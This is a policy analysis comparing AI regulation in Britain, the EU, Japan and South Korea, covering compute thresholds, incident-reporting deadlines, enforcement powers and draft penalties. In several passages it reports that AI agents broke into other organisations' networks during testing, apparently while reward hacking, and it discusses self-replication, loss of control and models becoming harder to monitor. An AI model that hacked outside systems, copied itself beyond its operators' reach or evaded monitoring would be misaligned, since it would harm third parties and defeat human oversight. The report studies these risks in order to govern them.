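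The G20 is a sensible place to try because both the United States and China belong to it, but it works by consensus and cannot enforce its agreements. China has already rejected a slowdown on American terms, and the White House showed in September that it wants the first look at American models. An agreement on reporting incidents seems much more likely than one on limits.

Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. Responsibility has been split among separate ministers for AI, cybersecurity and security, and a committee under the prime minister can settle disputes among them. The committee does not give the government any new power over companies.

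### A bill now or international principles first

Burnham is seeking an international agreement, and the Prime Minister's Office announced no dedicated AI bill alongside the Manchester Compact. That leaves open whether Britain needs its own law in the meantime.

The government's older position was that existing regulators should deal with AI where people use it. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied this to agents as well, so that the financial regulator would supervise an agent that a bank uses and the medical regulator would supervise one that makes diagnoses. These regulators know their industries, and a general AI law might duplicate their work. But the summer's incidents happened in laboratories, before the systems were put to any use that these regulators could supervise.

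On September 4 the chair of the Commons science committee raised the escape of OpenAI's agents with Narayan and asked whether voluntary commitments were enough or the government needed statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The White House's request to withhold models from AISI became public later that month, and it remains the best argument for a bill. A statute could require developers to let AISI test a model before they sell it in Britain. With such a law in place, a company would have had a legal reason to tell Washington that it could not simply wait. The law could also protect AISI's access if the companies themselves changed their minds.

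Ministers have moved some way towards this view. In July Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper was due to argue that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and that the world needed binding international guardrails, according to DIGIT. In August the government left open the possibility of legally requiring tests before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In a letter to another committee on September 23, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which commits it to very little.

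The main argument for waiting is that most developers are abroad, where a British law could not easily govern them. Narayan (2026) argued in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that openly distributed models make it impossible for a country to be an "isolated island". A demanding law might also lead companies to release their models late in Britain, or not at all, and to deal with the government through lawyers instead of cooperating. AISI's permission to switch off safety filters, for example, depends on trust that a statute cannot create.

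In the same speech, Narayan recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors. He said earlier laws to protect child workers had failed because the state could not enforce them, so institutions matter as much as laws. The example also supports his critics, because the Factory Act gave the inspectors a legal right to enter the mills. AISI has more than a hundred experts but no such right, so it can test a company's models only if the company agrees.

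Some campaigners want a much broader law. The *UK ASI Security Bill*, drafted by the anti-superintelligence group ControlAI, classes automated AI research as an activity that accelerates the arrival of superintelligence. The definition covers AI systems that carry out a substantial part of such research with material autonomy, including choosing hypotheses, designing models and running experiments. The bill addresses recursive self-improvement much more directly than the Manchester Compact, but it might also cover a university team that lets an agent run routine experiments overnight. The developers closest to recursive self-improvement are also mostly outside British jurisdiction.

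A narrower bill seems better. Britain could pass it without waiting for the G20, giving AISI the right to test models offered in Britain and requiring developers operating there to report serious incidents. Neither measure conflicts with an international agreement, and Britain would be asking other countries to accept rules it already applied. The bill would not cover research models that foreign companies never release. For those, Britain needs an agreement with other governments, especially that of the United States.

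## European Union: binding duties above national strategies

The European Union's 27 member states write their own AI strategies, but they cannot set their own duties for developers of frontier models. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state, sets those duties. The European Commission, the Union's executive, enforces them through its AI Office. The French and German strategies therefore don't contain the rules that matter most to a company selling a model in those countries.

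The Act began as a law about uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Legislators added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT launched in 2022, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the legal definition. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the most capable models, has a significant effect on the EU market through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, and can spread at scale through products built on the model.

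### The computing threshold

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. An operation is a single calculation, such as one addition or one multiplication. Developers can estimate the total, C, with a standard formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens of text used to train it. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust it, which gives the factor of six.

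The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, nearly four times the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on the same text would use about 9.4 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

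A developer can also use its hardware to estimate when a model will cross the threshold of 10^25 operations. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of capacity, together perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach the threshold after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The developer can calculate this before training starts, and the Act requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The developer may argue that the model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold.

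The threshold is public and easy to calculate, unlike the classified American benchmark for "covered frontier models". South Korea also uses a threshold of this kind. But such thresholds measure the computing used to train a model, not what the model can do. A company that trains a small model on a large one's answers may reproduce much of the large model's skill at hacking with far less computing. The Commission has the power to designate smaller models for such cases, but officials would first have to notice them.

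### Four duties for developers

The developer of a model with systemic risk must do four things:

- Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- Assess and reduce the systemic risks that may arise from developing, selling or using it.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies.
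- Protect the model, and the computers that hold it, against attack and theft.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Models already on the market before that date generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply. A code of practice, rather than the Act itself, specifies which tests a developer must run, how much risk is acceptable and how many days make a delay "undue".

### Loss of control and cyber offence in the Code of Practice

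Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission endorsed in 2025. Every company that follows the part on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) must assess four specified risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

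The Code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes it lists include deception, self-replication, resistance to having goals changed, and models that create or improve other models on their own. This definition is wider than Bengio and colleagues' because it also covers losses of control that are easy to reverse. The Code also brings recursive self-improvement into a company's risk assessment, which no current US federal measure does. However, it sets no limit on how much research a company may hand to its models.

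Cyber offence covers models that make large, sophisticated attacks possible, for example by finding software flaws automatically or attacking many targets at once. The wording mainly suits misuse. An agent that attacks a company to improve its own test score could fall under both headings, so its developer would have to examine its ability to attack under cyber offence and its tendency to do so under the other heading.

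A developer identifies the risks, estimates how likely and severe they are, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The developer itself defines "acceptable" in a framework it sends to the AI Office, so two companies could measure the same danger and reach different decisions. The AI Office can challenge either decision, but it has no published risk threshold to judge them against.

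The Code also requires qualified, independent evaluators to test the model, as well as the company's own staff, and the company must give the AI Office any reports these evaluators write. Outside testing is not required if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The second exception could matter because, as the European Commission acknowledges, most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. The Commission plans to establish a European evaluation capacity in 2027 and to propose criteria for who counts as qualified.

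Some critics doubt that loss of control belongs beside better-documented dangers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that would contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and the ability to replicate. It rated the overall evidence "weakly plausible", a judgment of the evidence's quality rather than a probability. Most of the experiments pointed towards the danger, but they used artificial settings and may not predict how a model behaves in real use.

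Uuk and colleagues conclude that regulators should neither dismiss the risk nor take resources from risks with stronger evidence. Their paper covers systems available up to mid-2025, a year before agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. Those incidents happened on real networks, so they have some of the realism that the experiments lacked, at least on reward hacking, but they do not show that a developer was unable to stop its system.

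### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Code turns "without undue delay" into a number of days, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
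| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

OpenAI could have met the five-day deadline in July 2026, since it publicly disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face a day after linking it to its agents. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. But the main attack had begun more than a week earlier, and the deadline cannot speed up detection because it starts only when a company finds out. If anything, a company that monitors its agents less closely has longer before it must report. Only the duty to assess and reduce risk, which includes monitoring, can correct for that.

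### Companies that signed and companies that did not

Most leading Western developers signed the Code, as Bertuzzi reports, but Meta did not. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

Developers may choose whether to sign the Code of Practice, but the Act's duties bind them either way. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a developer may demonstrate compliance in some other way. Compliance is easier to show for signatories because the AI Office already knows what to check, while a company with its own method must first persuade officials that the method is adequate.

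Open-weight models are a harder problem, and several of the strongest come from China. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some of its paperwork but not from the systemic-risk duties. The Commission could order such a model off the European market, and cloud companies and app stores would presumably comply, but thousands of people might already have a copy.

### Enforcement since August 2026

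The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WSGR. Refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is punishable on its own, according to Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, quoted in The Next Web.

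The AI Office prefers to begin with conversation. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission calls technical talks with developers the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Its requests have become more pointed since August:

- On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
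- On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a last resort. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.
- In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed requests covering security, outside evaluation and monitoring. They concerned the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the AI Office sent them because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report.
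- In November the Commission asked both companies for more. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relates.

All of these steps are questions or warnings. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves. The AI Office would need its own way to check, for example, how much computing a company used or whether its test results are accurate.

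The AI Office has few staff for this work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, that judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, such as engineers, who may be more useful than additional inspectors because they can see when a company ignores an alert.

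The Commission has few staff and must choose its priorities. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that it should not spend all its effort on cyberattacks and loss of control, because the Act also protects people from discrimination and other harms. Her objection is fair, since the law does not rank these dangers above the others. The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. Donald Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, The Next Web reports, and the developers most likely to face a penalty under the AI Act are also American.

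### Whether the Act covers a model in a laboratory

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question about models that escape a test environment.

The internal model that drove the attack on Hugging Face arguably falls outside the Act, which regulates models that a company places on the EU market and expressly excludes research, testing and development before that point. The exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it does not describe an accidental escape well.

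One argument for covering models before they are sold is that developers must reduce risks from a model's development as well as its use. The reference to development would achieve little if everything before the sale were exempt. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with its first large training run, and later versions from the same run count as the same model. The developer's duties could therefore extend to a research model that shares that run with a product already on sale in Europe.

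This second argument applies to research versions of existing products, which probably make up much of what laboratories test. It does not apply to a new model that a company trains from scratch and keeps to itself. Such a model might do most of the company's AI research without ever counting in law as placed on the market. No court has ruled on the question, and the Commission may prefer to get answers from the companies for as long as they give them voluntarily.

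### What the later amendments changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "omnibus", a package of amendments to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part on AI, which the Union has since adopted, postponed the main requirements for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring or critical infrastructure. It did not change the August 2026 powers over general-purpose models, according to WSGR.

The delay still matters for agents because it postpones the Act's most direct rules on traceability and guardrails for systems in use. These rules require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and to let people oversee them and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but for most of the listed uses they will now apply from December 2027. Even then, an agent that pays a company's suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, because paying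 invoices is not on the list.

### National strategies in France, Germany and Spain

Because the EU sets the duties on frontier developers, national strategies mostly cover spending and which institutions to build. France launched its strategy in 2018. In early 2025 it added INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security that brings together existing bodies, including the state cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. INESIA serves roughly as France's AI safety institute, but it cannot compel developers to do anything.

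Germany also adopted a strategy in 2018. It revised it in 2020 and raised planned spending from €3 billion to €5 billion, two years before ChatGPT and well before agents could work for days on their own. Its 2025 High-Tech Agenda aims for AI to generate a tenth of the country's economic output by 2030. Spain published a new strategy in 2024. By then it had created a dedicated agency to supervise AI, earlier than most of its neighbours.

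Member states can affect autonomous systems by funding people who know how to test agents, and the Commission's planned evaluation capacity would build on that expertise. They also supervise most businesses that use AI, because the AI Office is responsible mainly for models and for products that a model's own developer sells. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) warns that enforcement will depend on member states giving their authorities enough resources.

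France and Germany are also working with the Commission on a European Frontier AI Initiative to help Europe build advanced models. If it succeeds, the AI Office will have more developers to supervise.

### The Carnegie Europe critique

On July 6, 2026, shortly before the break-in at Hugging Face, the think tank Carnegie Europe published *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), which argues that EU law was unprepared for attacks by autonomous systems. According to the paper, Europe has plenty of rules, but they suit human attackers and predictable software. A regulator can test an ordinary product once because it behaves the same way every time. An agent's behaviour changes with its tools, its memory and what it reads, so one that passes a test today may be unsafe next month.

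They also think that the EU relies too much on developers and too little on the organisations that deploy agents. A well-trained model can still do harm if an employer gives it access to every mailbox and someone hides an instruction in an email. In one example they give, a coding error led Microsoft's Copilot assistant to summarise confidential emails for weeks, despite settings that should have prevented it. The fault was in the software between the model and the data, so an evaluation of the model would not have found it.

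The paper understates how much its main proposals overlap with existing law, because it discusses the AI Act's bans and high-risk uses but leaves out the Act's systemic-risk duties and the Code of Practice.

| Proposal | What EU law already requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor agents while they run | Developers must keep assessing systemic risks after release | A general duty for organisations that deploy agents |
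| Limit what agents may access and do | Developers must reduce systemic risks; high-risk uses need human oversight from December 2027 | Limits for everyday office agents |
| Log agents' actions | High-risk systems must keep logs from December 2027 | Logs for other agents, and identities that distinguish them from people |
| Report failures of autonomous systems | Developers report serious incidents; operators in critical sectors report significant cyber incidents | Near misses, and a common way to classify failures |
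| Suspend systems whose behaviour changes | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | A fast way to stop one agent inside one organisation |

The critique is therefore weakest on developers, who already have to assess their models repeatedly and report serious incidents, and strongest on deployers. A hospital that connects an agent to its email, for example, has duties under data protection and cybersecurity law, but no law requires it to give the agent its own identity or record what the agent does. The gap widened when the omnibus postponed the high-risk rules.

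Csernatoni and Pawlak identify two further gaps left by the systemic-risk duties. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where some of the most capable attack systems may appear. They also want rules on who may obtain high-risk access to models, cloud computing, hosting and payment services, and on when authorities may cut off a hostile user. An escaped agent renting its own computers would need the same services, so these rules might help against loss of control as well as crime.

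The July break-in shows a limit of their approach. They expect the most dangerous behaviour to emerge after deployment, but OpenAI's agents attacked during a test, before deployment. Live monitoring and secure logs would also have helped in the laboratory, but a duty that applies only to deployers would not have required them there.

The Commission published its own plan the day after the Carnegie paper. It contains nine actions and no new legislation, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. The Commission promises a blueprint by the end of 2026 for giving European organisations access to models with advanced hacking capabilities, and a platform where they can safely test such models for defence. The blueprint will add no obligations for developers. Most of the plan helps Europeans find and repair weaknesses faster, but it does not close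 the gap on deployers.

The Commission and its critics largely agree about Europe's dependence on US AI models. The Next Web reports that the EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June 2026. That month, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Commission wants the blueprint to include contingency measures for such a withdrawal. In the longer term, it wants Europe to build its own frontier models, which it expects to cost hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private investors.

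## Japan and South Korea: framework laws with a government plan

A framework law sets out principles, creates institutions and requires the government to draw up a plan, but leaves most of the detail for later. South Korea's parliament passed one for AI in December 2024, and Japan's followed in May 2025. South Korea's law includes safety duties for developers of the largest models, backed by small fines. Japan initially relied on companies' cooperation, but its government started work on penalties in November 2026.

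### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's AI Act is meant to promote AI research and the use of AI. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) says in *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）* that the Act was introduced because Japan lags in developing and using AI and because many of its people worry about the risks. The Act took full effect on September 1, 2025.

Japan's law was deliberately light on regulation. A government expert group, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, met seven times from July 2024 and heard from 15 researchers, businesses and others. It recommended national guidelines with which companies would cooperate, and said officials should make inquiries and then give guidance and advice. Existing laws for each industry would cover essential services. The group also advised the government to keep studying whether later risks required further measures.

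Four provisions of the Act matter here:

- Article 13 tells the government to write a guideline on the proper development and use of AI.
- Article 16 tells it to gather information, analyse cases in which AI has infringed someone's rights or interests, and give companies guidance and advice.
- Article 18 requires a Basic Plan for AI, which is Japan's national AI strategy.
- A supplementary article requires the government to review the law as circumstances change.

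The government adopted the Article 13 guideline in December 2025. The Cabinet Office's draft outline, *ＡＩ法に基づく指針骨子（案）の概要*, lists principles such as safety, transparency and accountability, and shows Japan's AI Safety Institute using the guideline as a basis for technical evaluations of models. The institute, which dates from 2024, cannot require developers to hand over models, and the Act does not penalize companies that breach the duties it places on them.

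### The Basic Plan and its revision in July 2026

The cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan on December 23, 2025, with the aim of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Six months later it was revising the plan. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reports that in the draft the government highlighted cyberattacks that exploit AI and promised closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers, and that officials had Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. The cabinet approved the second plan on July 14, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026). OpenAI's agents had begun their main attack on Hugging Face three days earlier, but Japanese officials could not yet have known about it.

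The Cabinet Office's final draft, *人工知能基本計画（案）*, is largely about agents. It defines agentic AI as AI that makes its own plan to reach a goal, then repeatedly executes, checks and corrects that plan. The Cabinet Office writes that such systems are starting to run whole operations autonomously in industry, government, research and national security, and that how well a country uses them directly affects its economic and military strength. Because Japan has a severe labour shortage, the government sees agents primarily as a source of badly needed labour.

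The Cabinet Office then divides the dangers into technical, social and security risks. The technical risks include a chain of faults that causes a large outage. The social risks include lost jobs and unclear responsibility when an agent acts. The security risk is the autonomous cyberattack, in which an agent finds a weakness in a system, plans an attack, carries it out and revises it along the way. The Cabinet Office adds that this threat has begun to materialise, with AI discovering previously unknown weaknesses.

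This precisely describes an autonomous cyberattack, whether a criminal ordered it or nobody did. But the governance chapter doesn't mention systems that escape their operators or resist shutdown, risks that China's TC260 had been writing about since 2024. Recursive self-improvement appears only as a welcome development, in a list of recent advances where the Cabinet Office notes that "AI creating AI" has become possible, by which it means practical AI programming.

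The plan names a lead body for almost every measure:

| Subject | What the plan calls for | Lead body and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in government offices | Rules for bringing in agents, and guidelines that encourage businesses to act voluntarily | Cabinet Office, with the Digital Agency and the communications and industry ministries |
| Harm caused by AI, including agents | Continued study of who should be liable | Cabinet Office |
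| Cyberattacks | A package called Project YATA-Shield | Cabinet Secretariat, with 11 other bodies |
| Crime and terrorism that exploit AI | Better capacity to investigate and respond | National Police Agency, with the Cabinet Secretariat and the communications ministry |
| Evaluation, traceability and guardrails | A much stronger AI Safety Institute | Cabinet Office, with the communications and industry ministries |
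| The AI Promotion Act | Faster Article 16 inquiries and constant review of the law | Cabinet Office |

Under a single item, the government is to build technical capacity, centred on the institute, for model evaluation, traceability, technical controls such as guardrails, and information sharing in a crisis. The institute is to recruit more specialists and get better evaluation facilities, and its results are to inform rules, guidelines and the work of ministries. Elsewhere in the chapter, the Cabinet Office wants the institute to actively evaluate high-performance AI to deter events that threaten national security.

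That list is sensible for a safety institute, but it covers what the state should be able to do. The item does not define traceability, set a deadline, or require any company to keep the logs that even a skilled institute would depend on.

The practical advice for companies is in the AI Guidelines for Business, which are also voluntary and are written jointly by the communications and industry ministries. On October 30 the communications ministry began work on a new version, due in March 2027, according to *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The proposal covers agents and robots. It assigns measures, such as minimal permissions and stopping a system when something goes wrong, to the developer, the company that provides the service or the company that uses it. For a hotel's booking agent, the developer might build a stop function,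 the provider might give the agent access to the booking system but not to the payroll, and the hotel might decide which night staff may stop it.

### YATA-Shield and the active cyber defence law

Project YATA-Shield is mostly about defending computers against AI, whoever is directing it. The Cabinet Office's draft describes warnings to operators of critical infrastructure, work that starts in finance and that other industries will then copy, and the use of powerful AI to search the government's most important systems for weaknesses. The AI Safety Institute is to gather information on how good models are at hacking and to test the models. *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in November the government added a $63 million package, which includes a team that uses AI to test for vulnerabilities.

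Japan also has a law for stopping a cyberattack in progress. The active cyber defence legislation, which parliament passed in the same month as the AI Promotion Act, lets the government analyse certain communications data that crosses Japan's borders. It also lets the police and, in serious cases, the armed forces enter and disable a computer being used to attack Japan. An independent commission normally has to approve such an operation first. The system took effect in October 2026.

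The governance chapter of the Basic Plan does not mention the defence law. The plan and the law are connected mainly through the Cabinet Secretariat, which coordinates national cybersecurity and leads YATA-Shield. The AI Promotion Act deals with those who build and use AI, while the defence law deals with the machine an attack comes from. If an agent on a rented server abroad broke into a power company in Osaka, analysts would trace the traffic to the server, the commission would approve a response and the police would disable the machine. They would not need to establish whether a person ordered the attack, which makes the law unusually well suited to an agent that acts on its own.

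An agent that copies itself to a second server before the police reach the first will keep running, and officials need time to trace each copy. Japan's government is trying to gain some of that time through earlier detection of threats. On July 31 it adopted a basic policy to help public bodies and infrastructure operators detect them, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan adopts cybersecurity policy for early threat detection* (2026).

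On October 27, the month the law took effect, Yuichiro Tamaki, who leads the Democratic Party for the People, said it might already be obsolete, according to 日本時事新聞's *国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起 攻撃型AIに備える「2.0」* (2026). Tamaki pointed to an attack on the internet company GMO and argued that attackers use AI without restrictions, while defenders use restricted models. He wants a revised law, which he calls "Active Cyber Defence 2.0". His complaint about restricted models is reasonable, but the problem is mainly access to the strongest models, which American companies control, and a Japanese law can do little about that.

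### Draft penalties in Japan

A working group under the Cabinet Office began reviewing the AI Promotion Act on October 28. On November 11 its officials proposed a safety duty for providers of powerful AI, along with reports to the state, official recommendations, and orders backed by penalties (日本時事新聞, *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案*, 2026). On November 27 the government's AI strategy panel presented the outline of a bill, which ministers want to finish early and submit to parliament (Jiji Press, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, 2026).

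In the outline of November 18, the working group explained the change by saying that some companies had refused to cooperate with inquiries under Article 16 (quoted in 日本時事新聞, 2026, *AI法見直しの骨子案*). It did not name the companies or the inquiries. It also cited growing concern since the start of 2026 about AI-assisted attacks and about serious harm from AI that behaves unexpectedly.

The group did not abandon the old approach entirely. It considers it inappropriate to regulate the development or use of AI as such, and it wants to punish only defiance of the state, which it calls an "indirect" penalty. The procedure would work roughly like this:

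1. The law obliges the provider of a sufficiently powerful AI service to take safety measures.
2. If serious harm occurs, the provider reports it. The government can also demand information when harm has occurred or is likely.
3. If the safety measures look inadequate, the government recommends changes.
4. If the provider does not act, the government orders it to.
5. A provider that fails to report or defies an order faces a penalty.

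A company that ran an agent carelessly would therefore not be fined for the carelessness itself, provided that it reported the results and then did as officials asked. This is gentler than the EU's AI Act, under which a breach of the safety duties is punishable in itself. The gentler approach suits agents, because nobody can yet specify in advance exactly which precautions are enough, but a court can easily tell whether a company responded to officials.

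The outline covers AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and AI that causes serious disruption by behaving in unexpected ways. *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays Kyodo news agency reports that present the bill as a response to threats such as loss of control. The term is used there in its milder sense, meaning AI that departs from what people expected. The bill still brings into Japanese law a danger that the Basic Plan had left out four months earlier.

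The law would cover a company if its AI is capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm and people in Japan already use its service to some extent. This would include foreign services, and Jiji Press believes the drafters were thinking of OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that only builds another firm's model into its own product would probably not have to meet all of the duties. The outline sets no capability threshold. The working group's papers compare the European computing threshold with California's, which is ten times higher, but the group has not chosen either threshold or another method. It has not set the size of the penalties either.

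Six companies gave evidence on November 11, and they disagreed. Anthropic's Japanese branch told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were insufficient. It supported binding rules that would require frontier developers to report serious incidents and produce a risk report every six months. It also asked that one evaluation and one report satisfy several governments. Google advised against a rigid approach and any duty that applies before a service is offered. It wanted incident reports limited to cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, a model developer in the SoftBank group, wanted the law to apply equally to foreign providers because otherwise the burden would fall on Japanese companies.

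Google's limit on reporting would save companies much paperwork, but it would leave out near misses and most of the laboratory incidents of summer 2026.

### The case for and against a law without penalties

Critics of the 2025 Act argued that a company with something to hide would decline to help. Defenders reasonably replied that companies doing business in Japan rarely want to offend its government, and that existing laws already punish hacking, fraud and negligence. They added that strict rules might have led foreign developers to delay launches in a country that was already behind in using AI, and that a flexible law lets officials adjust their advice in weeks.

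The refusals that the working group reported are good evidence for the critics, but it is hard to say how badly the Act failed without knowing how many companies refused or what officials had asked them. The defenders' appeal to existing laws is also weaker now, since laws against hacking do little about an attack that nobody intended. The government now seems to accept the critics' argument. According to IT之家, the new powers are meant to let it act against malicious companies that refuse to talk. Penalties for defiance keep most of what the defenders valued, because they would hardly affect a company that cooperates.

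### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Like Japan's, it promotes the industry and provides for a national plan, but it also imposes duties on companies. In certain cases they must tell people that they are dealing with AI, and they must label generative AI output. Extra rules apply to "high-impact" AI in areas such as medicine, energy and hiring. Article 32, which covers the safety of very large systems, is the provision most relevant to autonomous agents.

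Article 32 requires the company responsible for such a system to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to set up a way to monitor for safety incidents and respond to them. The company must then submit the results to the science and ICT ministry. The Act does not specify which dangers to look for, so a company could comply by assessing biased answers thoroughly and the risk of hacking only superficially.

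Both duties suit agents, whose behaviour can change after they pass a test. If a company notices in March that its agent has started collecting passwords, it cannot rely on a January assessment that found no problems.

An enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the European figure. A system must also use the most advanced technology and carry a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. The ministry therefore has some discretion over a system that meets the compute threshold.

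When the Act took effect, the ministry held that no model in South Korea or abroad met the criteria. This was already doubtful on computing power alone, since outside researchers had estimated that xAI's Grok 4 passed the 10^26 threshold in 2025. The ministry may have relied on the other two conditions, or on the fact that developers seldom publish their figures. As of the end of 2026, the leading American models have almost certainly passed the computing threshold. South Korean companies have much smaller budgets, so in practice the safety duty falls on foreign developers.

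The Korean Act's penalties are small and slow to take effect. The ministry can investigate a suspected breach of Article 32 and order the company to stop or correct it. Only a company that ignores the order faces a fine, of at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is negligible for a large developer. The ministry has also suspended fines for at least the first year, until January 2027, and during that time will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a death. Like the Japanese outline, the Act punishes defiance rather than the unsafe conduct itself.

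### The Korean action plan, the safety institute and new bills

South Korea's national AI strategy is the AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2028. Lee reports in *South Korea finalises AI action plan to advance into global top three* that the National AI Strategy Committee approved the plan after the cabinet had discussed a version on February 10, 2026. The plan aims to make the country one of the world's three leading AI powers by spreading AI throughout the economy and society. At the meeting where it approved the plan, the committee also approved a redesign of the government's information systems and a strategy for speeding up science with AI. An action plan can direct ministries and money towards safety, but it cannot add to what Article 32 requires of developers.

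The Korean AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 within a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. Its founding remit covers risks from the technical limits of AI, misuse by people, and the possible loss of control over AI. Few governments had included loss of control in a safety institute's remit so early, and Japan's Basic Plan still did not mention it in July 2026. The AI Basic Act gives the institute a legal basis for its research and evaluation. The power to investigate and give orders belongs to the ministry, so the institute cannot make a developer act if it finds that an agent evades its overseers.

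Members of parliament have started to fill the gaps. Between June 22 and August 3, 2026, they introduced nine bills to amend the Act, as 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, reports. Three of them concern security:

- Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and colleagues would make companies define an agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.
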